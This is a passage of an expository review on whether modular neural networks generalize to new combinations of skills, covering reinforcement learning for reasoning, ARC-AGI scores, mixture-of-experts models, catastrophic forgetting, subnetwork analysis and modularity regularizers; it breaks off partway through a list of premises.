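Developers usually use two stages to teach a language model to reason. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what each stage contributes to solving new combinations.

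Kong and colleagues describe a solution as a hierarchy of choices. Some choices pick a skill, such as substituting one expression into another, and others determine which earlier results the next step uses. They call these choices routing, but the choices are made in the written solution and don't involve switching parts of a network on or off.

Their condition for success on a new task is that every local group of choices it requires has a "local witness", meaning that the same group occurred together somewhere in training. For instance, suppose training included the chains A-B-D and E-B-C. The new chain A-B-C meets the condition because its two links, A-B and B-C, both appeared in training.

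This requirement is stricter than connected support. In the earlier example with four parts, the training pairs {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4} were enough to determine the answer for {1,4}, although parts 1 and 4 had never appeared together. If two skills have never appeared together in training, the local-witness condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the model has already learned which choices fit together. It shows that familiar links can form a consistent new solution, but not that training will make the model produce it.

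The role of reinforcement learning is easier to pin down. Suppose a useful step appears in a fraction p of the model's attempts, and attempts that contain it succeed more often by a margin Δ. Among successful attempts, the step's share is then higher than p by

p(1 − p)Δ / (overall success rate)

If the step appears in 20% of attempts, and attempts succeed 50% of the time with it and 10% of the time without it, the overall success rate is 18%. The formula gives an increase of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.18 = 0.36, so the step appears in 56% of the successes. Rewarding those successes makes the step more common. If the model never tries the step, p is zero and the reward can't make it more common, which is why Kong and colleagues want the worked solutions to cover all the skills first.

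A test of these ideas used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 24 string functions as skills and ten ways of passing results between steps. The prompts gave only the functions' names, so the model had to learn what each one does. After supervised fine-tuning on combinations of three skills, the model received the same amount of reinforcement learning on different material. The table gives its accuracy on new combinations of four skills.

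| Reinforcement learning on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| Single skills | 14.8% |
| Combinations of three skills | 42.6% |

Practice on single skills helped much less than practice on combinations. Kong and colleagues withheld eight of the 24 skills from reinforcement learning, although the model had already trained on them in fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped on tasks that used those skills. Adding the skills back individually recovered some of the lost accuracy on short tasks but little on longer ones. Adding back combinations that contained the skills recovered much more. The same happened when the researchers withheld one of the ten ways of passing results between steps, except that short combinations recovered more accuracy than long ones.

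Lake and Baroni's networks had the same trouble with "jump", which appeared only by itself in their training data. Evidently, both a small recurrent network and a pretrained model with billions of parameters can learn what a function does without learning to use it as part of something larger.

Another experiment instead withheld four skills from fine-tuning but included every skill in reinforcement learning. Accuracy on new combinations of three skills reached 36% after both stages, compared with 55% when fine-tuning had covered all the skills. The best results came when reinforcement learning used none of the combinations from fine-tuning.

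Kong and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that reinforcement learning breaks solutions down into reusable skills. The gains are large, but the separation is incomplete. In the experiment with 55% accuracy on new combinations of three, accuracy on familiar combinations was 98%. A model that had fully separated the skills and the ways of connecting them should have done about equally well on both.

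They also looked for the effect in published models by comparing the solutions that Qwen3-4B and a version trained for longer reasoning gave to 643 mathematics problems. A language model labelled the skill used in each step. The reasoning version used more varied sequences of two or three skills, which fits the idea that it recombines skills more flexibly. But this compares two finished models, and varied sequences aren't necessarily correct.

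### Scores on tasks with new rules

The best-known test of whether a solver can work out new rules is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, each puzzle has its own unstated rule. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after the rule is applied, works out the rule, and applies it to another grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people without special training solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

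Scores on it have risen very fast. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 and 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In December 2025, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified was Anthropic's Opus 4.5, with 37.6%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player must discover by playing. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. A typical error was mistaking a new game for one they already knew. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

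Scores like these rule out the idea that language models can only repeat combinations they have memorized. They are also mild evidence that large general networks can work without a designer who supplies the parts, since nobody gave these models a list of the rules in the puzzles. Beyond that, they provide little evidence about modularity.

The developers do not disclose how the leading models are built, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score can't be credited to either a modular or a monolithic design. Even if the design were published, showing that it explained the score would require a comparison model with the same training and size but a different internal division.

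Much of the performance also depends on how the model is run during the test. GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same network. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it saves. The other setup also preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so it can build on earlier work. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that two changes of this kind raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are available to every customer but not software made for the test, as he explained in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

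The ability to recombine may therefore depend partly on written notes rather than on the network's weights. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra recorded the mechanics of the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. A model that writes down one rule at a time and then applies the rules together resembles the transformers that wrote out their intermediate steps. The models of Pruthi and colleagues that had to answer at once could not use written steps in this way.

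Finally, nobody controlled which combinations the models had trained on. ARC Prize keeps its main test puzzles private, which limits direct leaks. It also intends the public training puzzles to contain all the background knowledge a solver needs, which is roughly the aim of compositional support. But commercial models also train on enormous amounts of other material, which may include similar puzzles. Without a list of the training combinations, nobody can tell how much of a 92.5% score came from new combinations, familiar ones or near-equivalents.

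### Models with built-in experts

Mixture-of-experts layers, one kind of modular architecture, are already common in large language models. In an ordinary transformer, each layer passes every token through the same feedforward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token.

The router multiplies the token's current internal representation by a matrix of trained weights to get one score per expert. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the layer uses the top two, their shares are e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 times the first expert's result plus 0.27 times the second's, and the layer doesn't run the other two experts for that token. The next token may go to different experts, and so may the same token in the next layer.

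This arrangement saves a lot of computation. Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active at a time. Adding experts gives a model more room to store knowledge without adding much computation to each answer.

This design does not specify what each expert should specialize in. Developers usually train the router along with the rest of the model and often add a penalty for uneven use. The penalty helps keep all the experts in use but does not make them specialize.

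The experts in a mixture-of-experts model can specialize by topic, but the architecture does not guarantee it. Mixtral's developers found that the router distributed text from scientific papers, biology and philosophy among the experts in almost the same way, and mathematics slightly differently. Patterns in surface form were clearer. For example, the router often sent indentation in computer code to the same experts. The developers of OLMoE, an open model from 2024, did find some experts that were much more active on code or scientific papers than chance would predict.

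Even a clear preference of this kind doesn't show that an expert has learned a reusable skill. An expert that handles Python indentation has a narrow job, but the model couldn't combine it with others to solve a new problem. An expert used often on scientific papers could be doing anything from recognizing citations to storing facts about proteins. To count as a module for a skill, an expert would have to do the same job wherever the skill is needed, and switching it off would have to damage that skill and have little effect on others.

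Developers can make experts separable if they control the training data. In FlexOlmo (Allen Institute for AI, 2025), the owners of different datasets each train their own expert alongside a shared public model. Developers can then combine the experts into one model without further joint training, and an owner can withdraw an expert later. Because the developers imposed this division by dataset, it is much like an oracle decomposition, except that the parts are sources of data rather than the skills a task requires.

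Better results on familiar topics would not show that a mixture-of-experts language model recombines skills. A theorem by Kawata and colleagues gives one reason to expect mixtures of experts to learn from fewer examples, but it concerns new data from the same clusters as the training data. A model with more experts could also score well because it has more parameters to store knowledge in.

A fair test would train a mixture-of-experts transformer and an ordinary one on the lookup-table sequences of Pruthi and colleagues, once with equal numbers of active parameters and once with equal numbers of total parameters. If each expert learned one table, the mixture should succeed on the new sequences where the ordinary transformer scored zero. But the experts may not specialize this way, because both networks can fit the training sequences by memorizing them, and training does not reward the router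 for sending the same table to the same expert in every sequence.

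## Whether modules reduce forgetting

Most of the networks described so far were trained on all their tasks together. A network trained on tasks one after another can lose an earlier skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Separate modules are an obvious remedy. But a network that keeps its old skills may still learn related skills no faster than before, and may still be unable to combine them, so an experiment that measures only forgetting doesn't show whether modules help with either problem.

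### How shared weights cause forgetting

Gradient descent changes every weight that affects the error on the current examples, including weights that an earlier task depends on.

Suppose a network has two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 2. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally until they reach (1, 1). Task B has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 3. The network answers 1, so the error is 2. A step of a tenth of the error raises w₁ from 1 to 1.2, which raises the answer to task A from 2 to 2.2. When the network gets task B right, w₁ is 3 and the answer to task A is 4. The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks, but w₂ doesn't affect the output on task B, so training on task B alone never lowers it.

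Now suppose that task A uses only w₂ and task B only w₁. Training on A sets w₂ to 2, training on B sets w₁ to 3, and the answer to A stays at 2. Modularity is a disadvantage if the correct answer to B is 1 instead of 3. The shared network would then get B right without training on it, because it learned w₁ = 1 from task A. The modular network would have to learn w₁ from scratch.

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, found the same trade-off in small networks and in people. In task A, they learned where six plants belong on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The winter position was always a fixed angle from the summer one, such as 120 degrees. Task B used six new plants and an angle that was the same, 30 degrees different or 180 degrees different. After a change of 30 degrees, the networks learned B quickly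 but then applied its angle to the plants from A. After a change of 180 degrees, they learned B slowly and remembered A. These networks had no built-in modules, but after the larger change they stored the two tasks in separate directions of their hidden activity. People also showed more interference after the smaller change.

### Evolving networks with fewer connections

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, tested whether modularity reduces forgetting in simulated animals that forage for food. An animal sees four foods every day in summer and four others every day in winter. In each season, two of the foods are nutritious and two are poisonous. Which ones are poisonous is random for each life, so the animal has to learn by eating. A season lasts five days and a life lasts three years. An animal that remembers the summer foods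 through the winter avoids poison from the first day of the next summer.

A small neural network controls each animal. The researchers evolved populations of 400 networks for 20,000 generations, randomly changing the connections of each offspring. During an animal's life, a connection changes according to the joint activity of the two neurons it links, and special neurons can switch this learning on or off in particular parts of the network. In 100 runs, selection favoured good foraging. In another 100, it also favoured networks with fewer connections, because earlier research had found that this produces modular networks.

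An animal that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The values below are medians, except for the last row. Q measures how separate the wiring is, and Béna and Goodman also used it.

| | Foraging only | Foraging and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Score if learned weights reset after every season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Number of connections | 82 | 35.5 |
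| Modularity Q | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Runs with a separate module for reward signals | 4% | 31% |

The second row is a control in which the researchers erased all the animals' memories at the end of each season. This removed the advantage of the connection cost, so the advantage must have come largely from remembering. Networks without the connection cost did better when their memories were erased, presumably because old knowledge interfered with new learning.

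Whether the benefit came from modularity is much less certain. Adding a connection cost cut the number of connections by more than half but raised Q only slightly, and scores correlated more strongly with sparse wiring than with modularity. Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity itself may have reduced forgetting. Networks with a separate reward module scored higher than the others, 0.87 against 0.80, but nearly all of them came from the runs with a connection cost, so sparsity could also explain the difference. The reward module also separated learning signals from food signals, which is different from separating what was learned in summer from what was learned in winter.

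In *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, Velez and Clune (2017) write that the earlier study left its main theory untested for this reason. They used a simpler foraging task and placed two sources of a simulated chemical at opposite ends of the network. The chemical enabled learning only in nearby neurons, on one side in summer and on the other in winter. Separate groups of connections came to handle the two seasons, and the networks retained 91.8% of what they knew from one season to the next, compared with 29.6% without the chemical. The networks without it almost certainly remembered nothing useful. They knew both seasons at once 84 times, exactly the number chance would produce. Summer and winter had the same rule in 14 of the 80 test lives, and each life had six seasons.

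This is better evidence that separate modules prevent forgetting, but the designers had tied each source to a season, much like an oracle decomposition. In preliminary experiments, evolution had trouble placing the sources. The connection cost made no difference to performance this time, and Velez and Clune attribute this to the easier task. But the networks with a connection cost and no chemical also forgot each season, so the cost alone does not reliably prevent forgetting. Neither foraging study tested new combinations.

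### Freezing old modules and adding new ones

In larger networks, designers can stop training the old modules. Salatiello points out that training on one task cannot interfere with parameters trained only on another. Some designs freeze the whole network after each task and add new modules beside it. Others choose a path through one large network for each task, train that path and then freeze it.

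Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, combine freezing with reuse. Their network has several layers, and each task uses one module per layer. A new task goes through four steps:

1. The algorithm adds a new, untrained module to every layer.
2. It finds the earlier task whose features best classify the new examples.
3. It tries paths that keep some of that task's lower modules and use new modules above them. With three layers there are four such paths, which keep three, two, one or none of the old modules. Only the new modules train.
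4. It keeps the best path and adds its new modules to the library.

Later learning can neither harm nor improve performance on old tasks. The network also receives the task number during the test, so it never has to determine which path to use.

This search cannot combine modules from two different earlier tasks. Valkov, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning*, present a method called PICLE that can. Each of their problems is a yes-or-no question about two pictures, such as whether both show a number less than 5, and combines a type of picture with a pattern to look for. With eight layers, the sixth problem in a sequence allows up to 6⁸ paths, or about 1.7 million, and testing even one normally requires training it. PICLE estimates how well an old module would fit by comparing the inputs it would receive with those it was trained on,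 then trains only a few candidates.

Valkov and colleagues measured forgetting as the change in accuracy on each problem between first learning it and the end of the sequence. They measured transfer as the gain in accuracy on the last problem compared with a network trained only on that problem. All values in the table are in percentage points.

| Method | Average change on old problems | Gain when an early problem returns with less data | Gain on a new combination with few examples |
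|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One network, with a penalty for changing important weights | −18.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| One network, with stored examples from old problems | −11.1 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Library of Veniat and colleagues | 0 | 34.3 | 11.4 |
| PICLE | 0 | 34.3 | 46.1 |

Forgetting is easy to prevent, since separate networks avoid it without any reuse. The two libraries perform equally well when a familiar problem returns, so testing only on familiar problems would not have revealed the large difference between them on a new combination. PICLE succeeded on the new combination because it could join the modules for a picture type from one problem to the modules for a pattern from another.

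As in the earlier library, the identity of each problem is known. The sizes are also unequal, because a library can grow with every problem while the single-network methods use the same parameters throughout. This difference matters less in the comparison with separate networks. On a sequence of 100 problems with coloured pictures, PICLE averaged 69.7% accuracy, the library of Veniat and colleagues 65.6% and separate networks 55.0%, so reusing modules improved accuracy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that separate modules reduce interference in robots but have to be retrieved, routed and maintained.

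### Comparisons at equal size

Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, gave the plant task to two recurrent networks with 50 units each. One network was a single group of units. The other had two modules of 25 units, and the researchers sent the plants from task A to one module and those from task B to the other, in both training and testing.

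The modular network remembered task A in every condition. The single network remembered about as well if its weights started large, but forgot much more if they started small and the angle changed. Small starting weights lead to a compact internal code, so the two tasks have to use the same few directions. Forgetting was worst after the change of 180 degrees, the condition in which Holton and colleagues found no forgetting. Their networks were linear and not recurrent, so the effect of similarity apparently depends on the type of network.

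The modular network's low forgetting is close to guaranteed, because in the equations that Korte and colleagues give, a module with no input has no output, so training on task B changes nothing that task A uses. As in the two-weight example, the modules act almost as separate networks, and learning task A first helped the modular network little with task B, even when both tasks had the same angle. The networks compared also have the same number of units but different numbers of recurrent connections. A group of 50 units has 2,500, while two groups of 25 have 1,250 in total.

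*Monarch-MoE* (2026) changes the design of the expert modules added to a model that handles both pictures and text. On one sequence of tasks, it compares the new design with a baseline that has the same number of parameters. With the new design, the score on the first task fell by 3.0 percentage points instead of 26.0, and the average score at the end was 51.2 instead of 48.0. However, the average score immediately after learning each task was 3.7 points lower. On a second sequence, the new experts made three existing methods forget less but lowered their final scores. A model that learns less has less to forget, so papers need to report scores alongside any measure of forgetting.

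### Adding skills to pretrained models

Developers often add a skill to a language model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. *CRMA* (2026) reports almost no forgetting when a model trains in turn on five subject areas, including law and medicine, with separate modules. A control experiment in the paper suggests that the separate modules account for nearly all of this benefit. Continuing to train the shared part of the model, instead of freezing it, lowered the loss on unseen text by only 2% in a 7-billion-parameter model and not at all in a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

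In *WeAct* (2026), an agent chooses which adapter to use as one of its actions. Adding an adapter for code without retraining the others did not lower scores on the older tests that the paper reports. Because the old adapters were frozen, this mostly tests whether the agent still chooses well from a larger library, which is a more realistic problem than using a module the experimenter has selected.

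Storing a new skill in a separate module, such as an adapter, can protect old skills without making the new one easy to combine with them. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) compares a common type of adapter with two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and learn only special input tokens. One of these two, which gives the model a new "word" for the skill, consistently combined the new skill with skills held out of its training. The adapter did worst on these combinations, although all three methods were nearly perfect on the kinds of combination used in training.

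Small networks have recombined skills learned in sequence. Mfougouon Njupoun (2026), in *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning*, adjusts gates that strengthen or suppress modules. He reports that the network retained earlier skills well and succeeded on unseen tasks after using a few examples to set the gates.

The test in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025) is easier to interpret because its tasks have explicit phases. A recurrent network learned two types of response without a memory phase, then the first type with one. The new task combined the second type with a memory phase. The researchers froze the recurrent network and trained only the part of the model that infers the sequence of phases, and the model learned the new task within a few trials. Every phase had already occurred in training, so the experiment tests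 recombination under compositional support. The researchers could arrange this by hand because the set of tasks was small.

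## Whether networks that become modular in training generalize better

For most of the modular networks discussed so far, a designer supplied the modules or the rule for using them. Ordinary training might also produce reusable parts. Researchers who have looked for such parts in trained networks disagree about what they found, and there is less evidence on whether networks with clearer parts generalize better.

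### Searching a finished network for its parts

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks in the usual way, froze the weights and then trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. They trained the mask on only part of the task, such as the addition problems for a network that can add and multiply. A penalty pushes the mask to delete every weight that part doesn't need, so the remaining weights are the ones the network uses for it. The method is fairly stable. In an image network, two masks trained separately for the same target shared 93% of the weights that either one kept.

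They looked for specialization, meaning that different functions use different weights, and reuse, meaning that the same function uses the same weights wherever it occurs.

To test specialization, they trained a network to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, with the same input and output units for both operations. To test reuse, they trained a network to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own input and output units. The calculation is the same, so one set of hidden weights could compute both sums. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs for feedforward networks. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

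| Weights in use | First sum | Second sum | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only those kept for the first sum, or for addition | 100% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| All the others | 20% | 94% | 13% | 69% |

With the weights for the first sum removed, the network still got 94% of the second sums right, so it had learned addition once for each sum, in largely separate weights. The weights for addition and multiplication overlapped more, although the operations differ. Whether weights were shared apparently depended more on where the numbers enter and leave the network than on the operation, whereas a designer would want the operation to matter more.

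The method can detect reuse when it exists. When the researchers edited the input and output weights by hand so that the hidden layers could not tell the two sums apart, the masks for the two sums overlapped almost completely in those layers. But the network may contain more than two adders. When the researchers deleted one sum's hidden weights and left the input and output layers intact, accuracy on both sums stayed around 90%.

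Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is rare because it requires routing. To use one adder for both sums, the network has to bring c and d to it in the same form as a and b, then send the results to different places. In an ordinary network, the same weights have to both move and transform the numbers, and learning addition again seems to be easier than reusing the first adder.

They also applied the method to SCAN, the set of artificial commands. They trained a recurrent network and a transformer on a random selection of its commands, so that the weights could handle every kind. Then they trained a mask only on the training part of a harder split, such as the one where "jump" occurs only by itself, and tested the surviving weights on longer "jump" commands. If the network had separate weights for "jump" and "twice", both sets should survive, because the training commands "jump" and "walk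 twice" require them. But accuracy dropped sharply, and the mask had deleted almost half of the recurrent network's output weights for the jump action. A transformer trained on five kinds of mathematics problem showed a similar drop when they trained its mask only on the easy ones.

The networks therefore seem to have weights for particular combinations, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Recognizing "jump" in a one-word command may take fewer weights than recognizing it in a long one, and the penalty deletes every weight the short command doesn't need. The masked networks also did much better than networks trained only on the harder split, so some of their knowledge carried over.

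### Subnetworks for sub-tasks

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used a similar method to look for specific sub-tasks. In one task, the network sees four pictures, each showing two shapes. In three, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network has to pick the picture that breaks this rule. It could do so with one detector for "inside" and another for "touching", or it could learn the combination as a single pattern.

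Lepori and colleagues trained a mask on a version of the task in which only "inside" mattered. If the network has separate detectors, the weights the mask keeps should find the odd picture when its shapes touch without one being inside the other, and fail when one is inside the other without touching it. The rest of the network should do the reverse. They tested two convolutional networks on pictures and BERT-Small, a small language model, on sentences. The sentence rules combined, for example, whether the subject was singular or plural with whether the verb was.

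In all 16 combinations of network, task and sub-task, the subnetworks were significantly better at their own sub-task than at the other one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers also found such subnetworks in random, untrained networks. Deleting the subnetwork is a better test, since subnetworks from random networks did not pass it. In trained networks, deletion had a significant effect in only 8 of the 16 cases. One network whose task involved both contact and the number of shapes seemed to handle contact in a small separate part, while counting was spread more widely.

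BERT-Small networks pretrained on general text separated the sub-tasks more consistently than those trained from scratch, but they were not more accurate. Two of the three pretrained networks reached only about 65% on a pronoun task that all three networks trained from scratch had solved. Pretraining did not make the image networks more modular.

### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find that different functions often use different weights, but they disagree about whether networks reuse those weights. Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks don't recombine their parts flexibly. Lepori and colleagues object that the SCAN experiment divided the commands into groups but didn't look for the operations that make up each command. A network could have one subnetwork for "repeat", which turns "jump twice" into two jumps, and still have extra weights for particular commands.

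The objection is fair, but Lepori and colleagues' experiments don't demonstrate reuse either. They show that a network can separate "inside" from "touching" within one task, not that it would use the same "inside" detector in another. A network can therefore have specialized parts, as Lepori and colleagues found, and still learn the same function again for each new use, as Csordás and colleagues found. Neither study withheld combinations while the networks themselves were training, and Lepori and colleagues say the link between this kind of structure and compositional generalization is still unclear.

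Newer studies have found some evidence of reuse in transformers. In *Assign and Add*, small transformers learned modular addition (addition that keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number) with numbers that were either given directly or first assigned to a variable. The same part of the network did the addition in both cases, and the transformers succeeded on new combinations of variables and numbers. Mondorf and colleagues (2025) located the circuits for ten string-editing operations in a transformer. Circuits for similar operations overlapped, and the researchers could combine circuits to represent more complex operations.

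The transformers may do better because attention can carry a variable's value to the adder, so the adder's weights don't have to handle the routing. Csordás and colleagues doubted that this would work in general. In a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so an ordinary transformer has to do it in a later layer with its own weights.

### An index of modularity

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* directly compares modularity with success on new combinations. Its Compositional Modularity Index measures how consistently a network's internal activity responds when one component of the input changes.

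They estimate it by activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a network into another. For instance, a researcher could run a network on "walk twice" and "jump twice", then replace one layer's activity in the "walk twice" run with its activity from the "jump twice" run. If the layer represents the verb separately from "twice", the output should change from two walks to two jumps. The same replacement in "walk thrice" should produce three jumps. In a network that stores whole commands, the effect would vary with the rest of the command.

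Their theorem concerns networks whose index on the training data is at least M₀. It limits how much worse such a network can do on new combinations than on training data, beyond the gap it would show on ordinary test data:

extra gap ≤ C · (1 − M₀) + statistical terms

C is a constant. If M₀ were 0.95, the extra gap could be at most 0.05 with a C of 1, or 0.5 with a C of 10. The bound is tight up to a constant factor, so any improvement would come mainly from a better value of C. It gives a guarantee for networks with a high index but doesn't imply that networks with a low index will fail.

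Such a theorem also needs an assumption about which combinations occur in training. In the earlier example with four parts, no measurement on the two training pairs could have shown that the network with swapped weights would fail on a new pair.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi measured the index in four kinds of transformer: a standard one, a Universal Transformer (which applies the same layer repeatedly), one with an added component for relations between items, and a modular one. They tested the models on SCAN and on COGS, in which models translate English sentences into a formal notation for their meaning. The correlation between the index and accuracy on the harder tests was 0.94 (p < 10⁻⁶). If this correlation holds up, the index would be useful because it requires no labelled examples of new combinations.

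The correlation is limited evidence that modularity causes better generalization. By the standard test, a correlation of 0.94 needs at least 14 data points to reach the reported significance, but four designs on two benchmarks give only eight. The calculation presumably includes several measurements of each design, which are not independent. The modularity index also rose earlier in training in designs with a stronger built-in tendency towards modularity, so the design itself could cause both the high index and the high accuracy. The website of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists the paper without naming a track or workshop, so it is unclear how thoroughly reviewers have checked it.

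*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) suggests that a network's internal structure and its accuracy do not always develop together. It examines grokking, in which accuracy on unseen cases rises long after the network has learned the training data. Depending on the training data, transformers could reach high accuracy on unseen cases without forming a particular internal reasoning path, or form the path without reaching high accuracy. Even a fully formed path transferred poorly to new knowledge.

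### Modules that emerge from noise

Comparing networks after training cannot show whether modularity caused better generalization. Researchers can instead push some networks towards modularity during training and compare them with others. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* describes a way to encourage modularity during training.

The main task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a different function of one input. With ordinary training, the network mixed the inputs in its hidden layers and separated them again before the output. Adding noise of the same size to every neuron didn't change this. But when the noise grew with a neuron's activity, the connections separated into four groups, one per input.

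Training with noise favours networks that keep inputs apart over networks that carry irrelevant inputs and cancel them later, because noise remains after the inputs cancel. Suppose an output should be 1. One neuron with activity 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 gives the right answer, but so do two neurons with activities 4 and 3 and weights 1 and −1. If each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10% of its activity, the variance of the output is 0.01 with one neuron and 0.25 with two.

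The researchers used this to derive a penalty that needs no noise. For each neuron, the penalty is the squared activity times the sum of the squared outgoing weights, which gives 1 for the single neuron and 16 + 9 = 25 for the pair. In networks with ReLU-type neurons, the penalty also produced four groups. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights did not, and the new penalty had less effect in networks whose neurons level off at high activity. When the task required mixing two of the inputs first, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept everything separate after that.

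The drawback is that the number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with D, the number of independent functions. The researchers argue that this is because a network with no prior knowledge needs enough nearby examples to learn that an output doesn't depend on the other inputs. If five points per dimension are enough, the count is roughly D × 5^D, which is 50 for two functions, 2,500 for four and more than three million for eight. In this experiment, finding the modules therefore required about as much data as matched modules are supposed to save.

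Networks trained with the penalty coped better with noise during the test than networks with the ordinary weight penalty. This advantage appeared as the amount of training data increased, at about the same point as the modules. The modules may not be the cause, because the penalty comes from a formula for the damage that noise does, and so should make networks more robust to noise even if their connections stayed mixed.

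### The separate test with built-in modules

The same paper's evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from the comparison mentioned earlier between a network with built-in modules, a dense network and a bottleneck network. None of them trained with the new penalty. They learned the bell-shaped function

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

on points inside a circle where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The test used the other two quarters of the circle. The bottleneck network had the same narrow middle as the modular one but mixed the inputs in its first layer.

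The modular network's error was nearly the same on the test quarters as on the training quarters, while the other two networks did much worse on the test quarters. The bottleneck network was one of those two, so the benefit came from keeping the inputs apart and not from the narrow middle. The result was similar when the networks learned combinations of random sine waves with random patches of the input range left out.

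Even so, in two or three of every 20 runs, the modular network learned a different solution that fit the training quarters but failed on the test quarters. In its simplest form, each module squares its input but keeps the sign, and the last layers ignore the sign of the total. This gives the right answer when both inputs are positive or both are negative, but at (0.5, −0.5) the signed squares cancel and the network returns 1 instead of 0.37. The researchers dropped the five highest and five lowest errors from each average, which excludes these runs.

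The training data allow this mistake because positive values of one input never occur with negative values of the other. The two quarters are nearly as separate as the pairs {1,2} and {3,4} in the four-part example, so the right architecture doesn't fully determine the answer here either.

The paper doesn't test whether networks that became modular through the penalty also do better outside the training region.

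### From correlation to cause

If modular networks do generalize better, other factors could explain both the modularity and the better generalization. Regularization, any penalty or noise that discourages complicated solutions, can separate a network's connections into modules and also make memorization harder. Varied training data can have the same two effects. Redhardt and colleagues found that perceptrons with more readable task parts did better on new combinations, but those perceptrons had trained on different shares of the tasks, which could explain both differences. A network trained on independent functions can also become modular and generalize easily because of the task, even if neither causes the other.

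The easiest check is to train many networks with the same design, data and penalty but different random starts, then see whether the more modular ones do better on held-out combinations. Any correlation couldn't come from differences in design, data or penalty strength, although a favorable start might still cause both modularity and better performance.

Experiments that vary the penalty would give stronger evidence. Researchers could train some networks with the noise-based penalty and others with an ordinary weight penalty, match their training error, and test them on withheld combinations. But the noise-based penalty also lowers activity, which might itself improve generalization, so they would need to keep the penalty while preventing modules from forming. Using neurons that level off at high activity is a rough way to do this, since the penalty affects their wiring less. If the penalty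 improves generalization by making networks modular, it should help these networks much less.

The two-sum task would allow a cleaner experiment on reuse. Researchers could train a network on every pair of numbers for a + b but leave some pairs out for c + d. A network with one shared adder should get the missing pairs right, while a network with two adders would have to generalize from the pairs its second adder was trained on. Researchers could then force the network to share its hidden layers, using the hand edit that Csordás and colleagues used to check their masks. If this corrected the answers for c + d, it would show that reuse caused the improvement, because the network's training would be the same.

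## Whether better generalization can make training choose decomposable networks

If modular networks generalize better, that advantage might explain why some networks become modular. Evolution works roughly this way, because animals that cope with unfamiliar conditions leave more offspring. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single network to lower its error on the current examples, so an advantage on other examples can affect the weights only if something in the training process responds to it.

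### The argument and its premises

Much of the discussion has taken place on online forums about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *Selection Theorems*, a series of posts on modularity, began at the AI Safety Camp in 2022, where John Wentworth mentored the team. The team wanted to know why organisms have distinct organs while networks evolved in simulations usually don't develop distinct parts, and they hoped to prove which conditions favour modular systems.

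*Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, an exploratory post on the same forum, gives the central inference in a reply to a reader: "Since modularity causes generalization, selecting for generalization selects for modularity." The reply is about networks whose goals change during training. To apply it to ordinary training, one needs three premises:

1. Networks that decompose a task generalize better than networks that don't.
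2. Training rewards better generalization.
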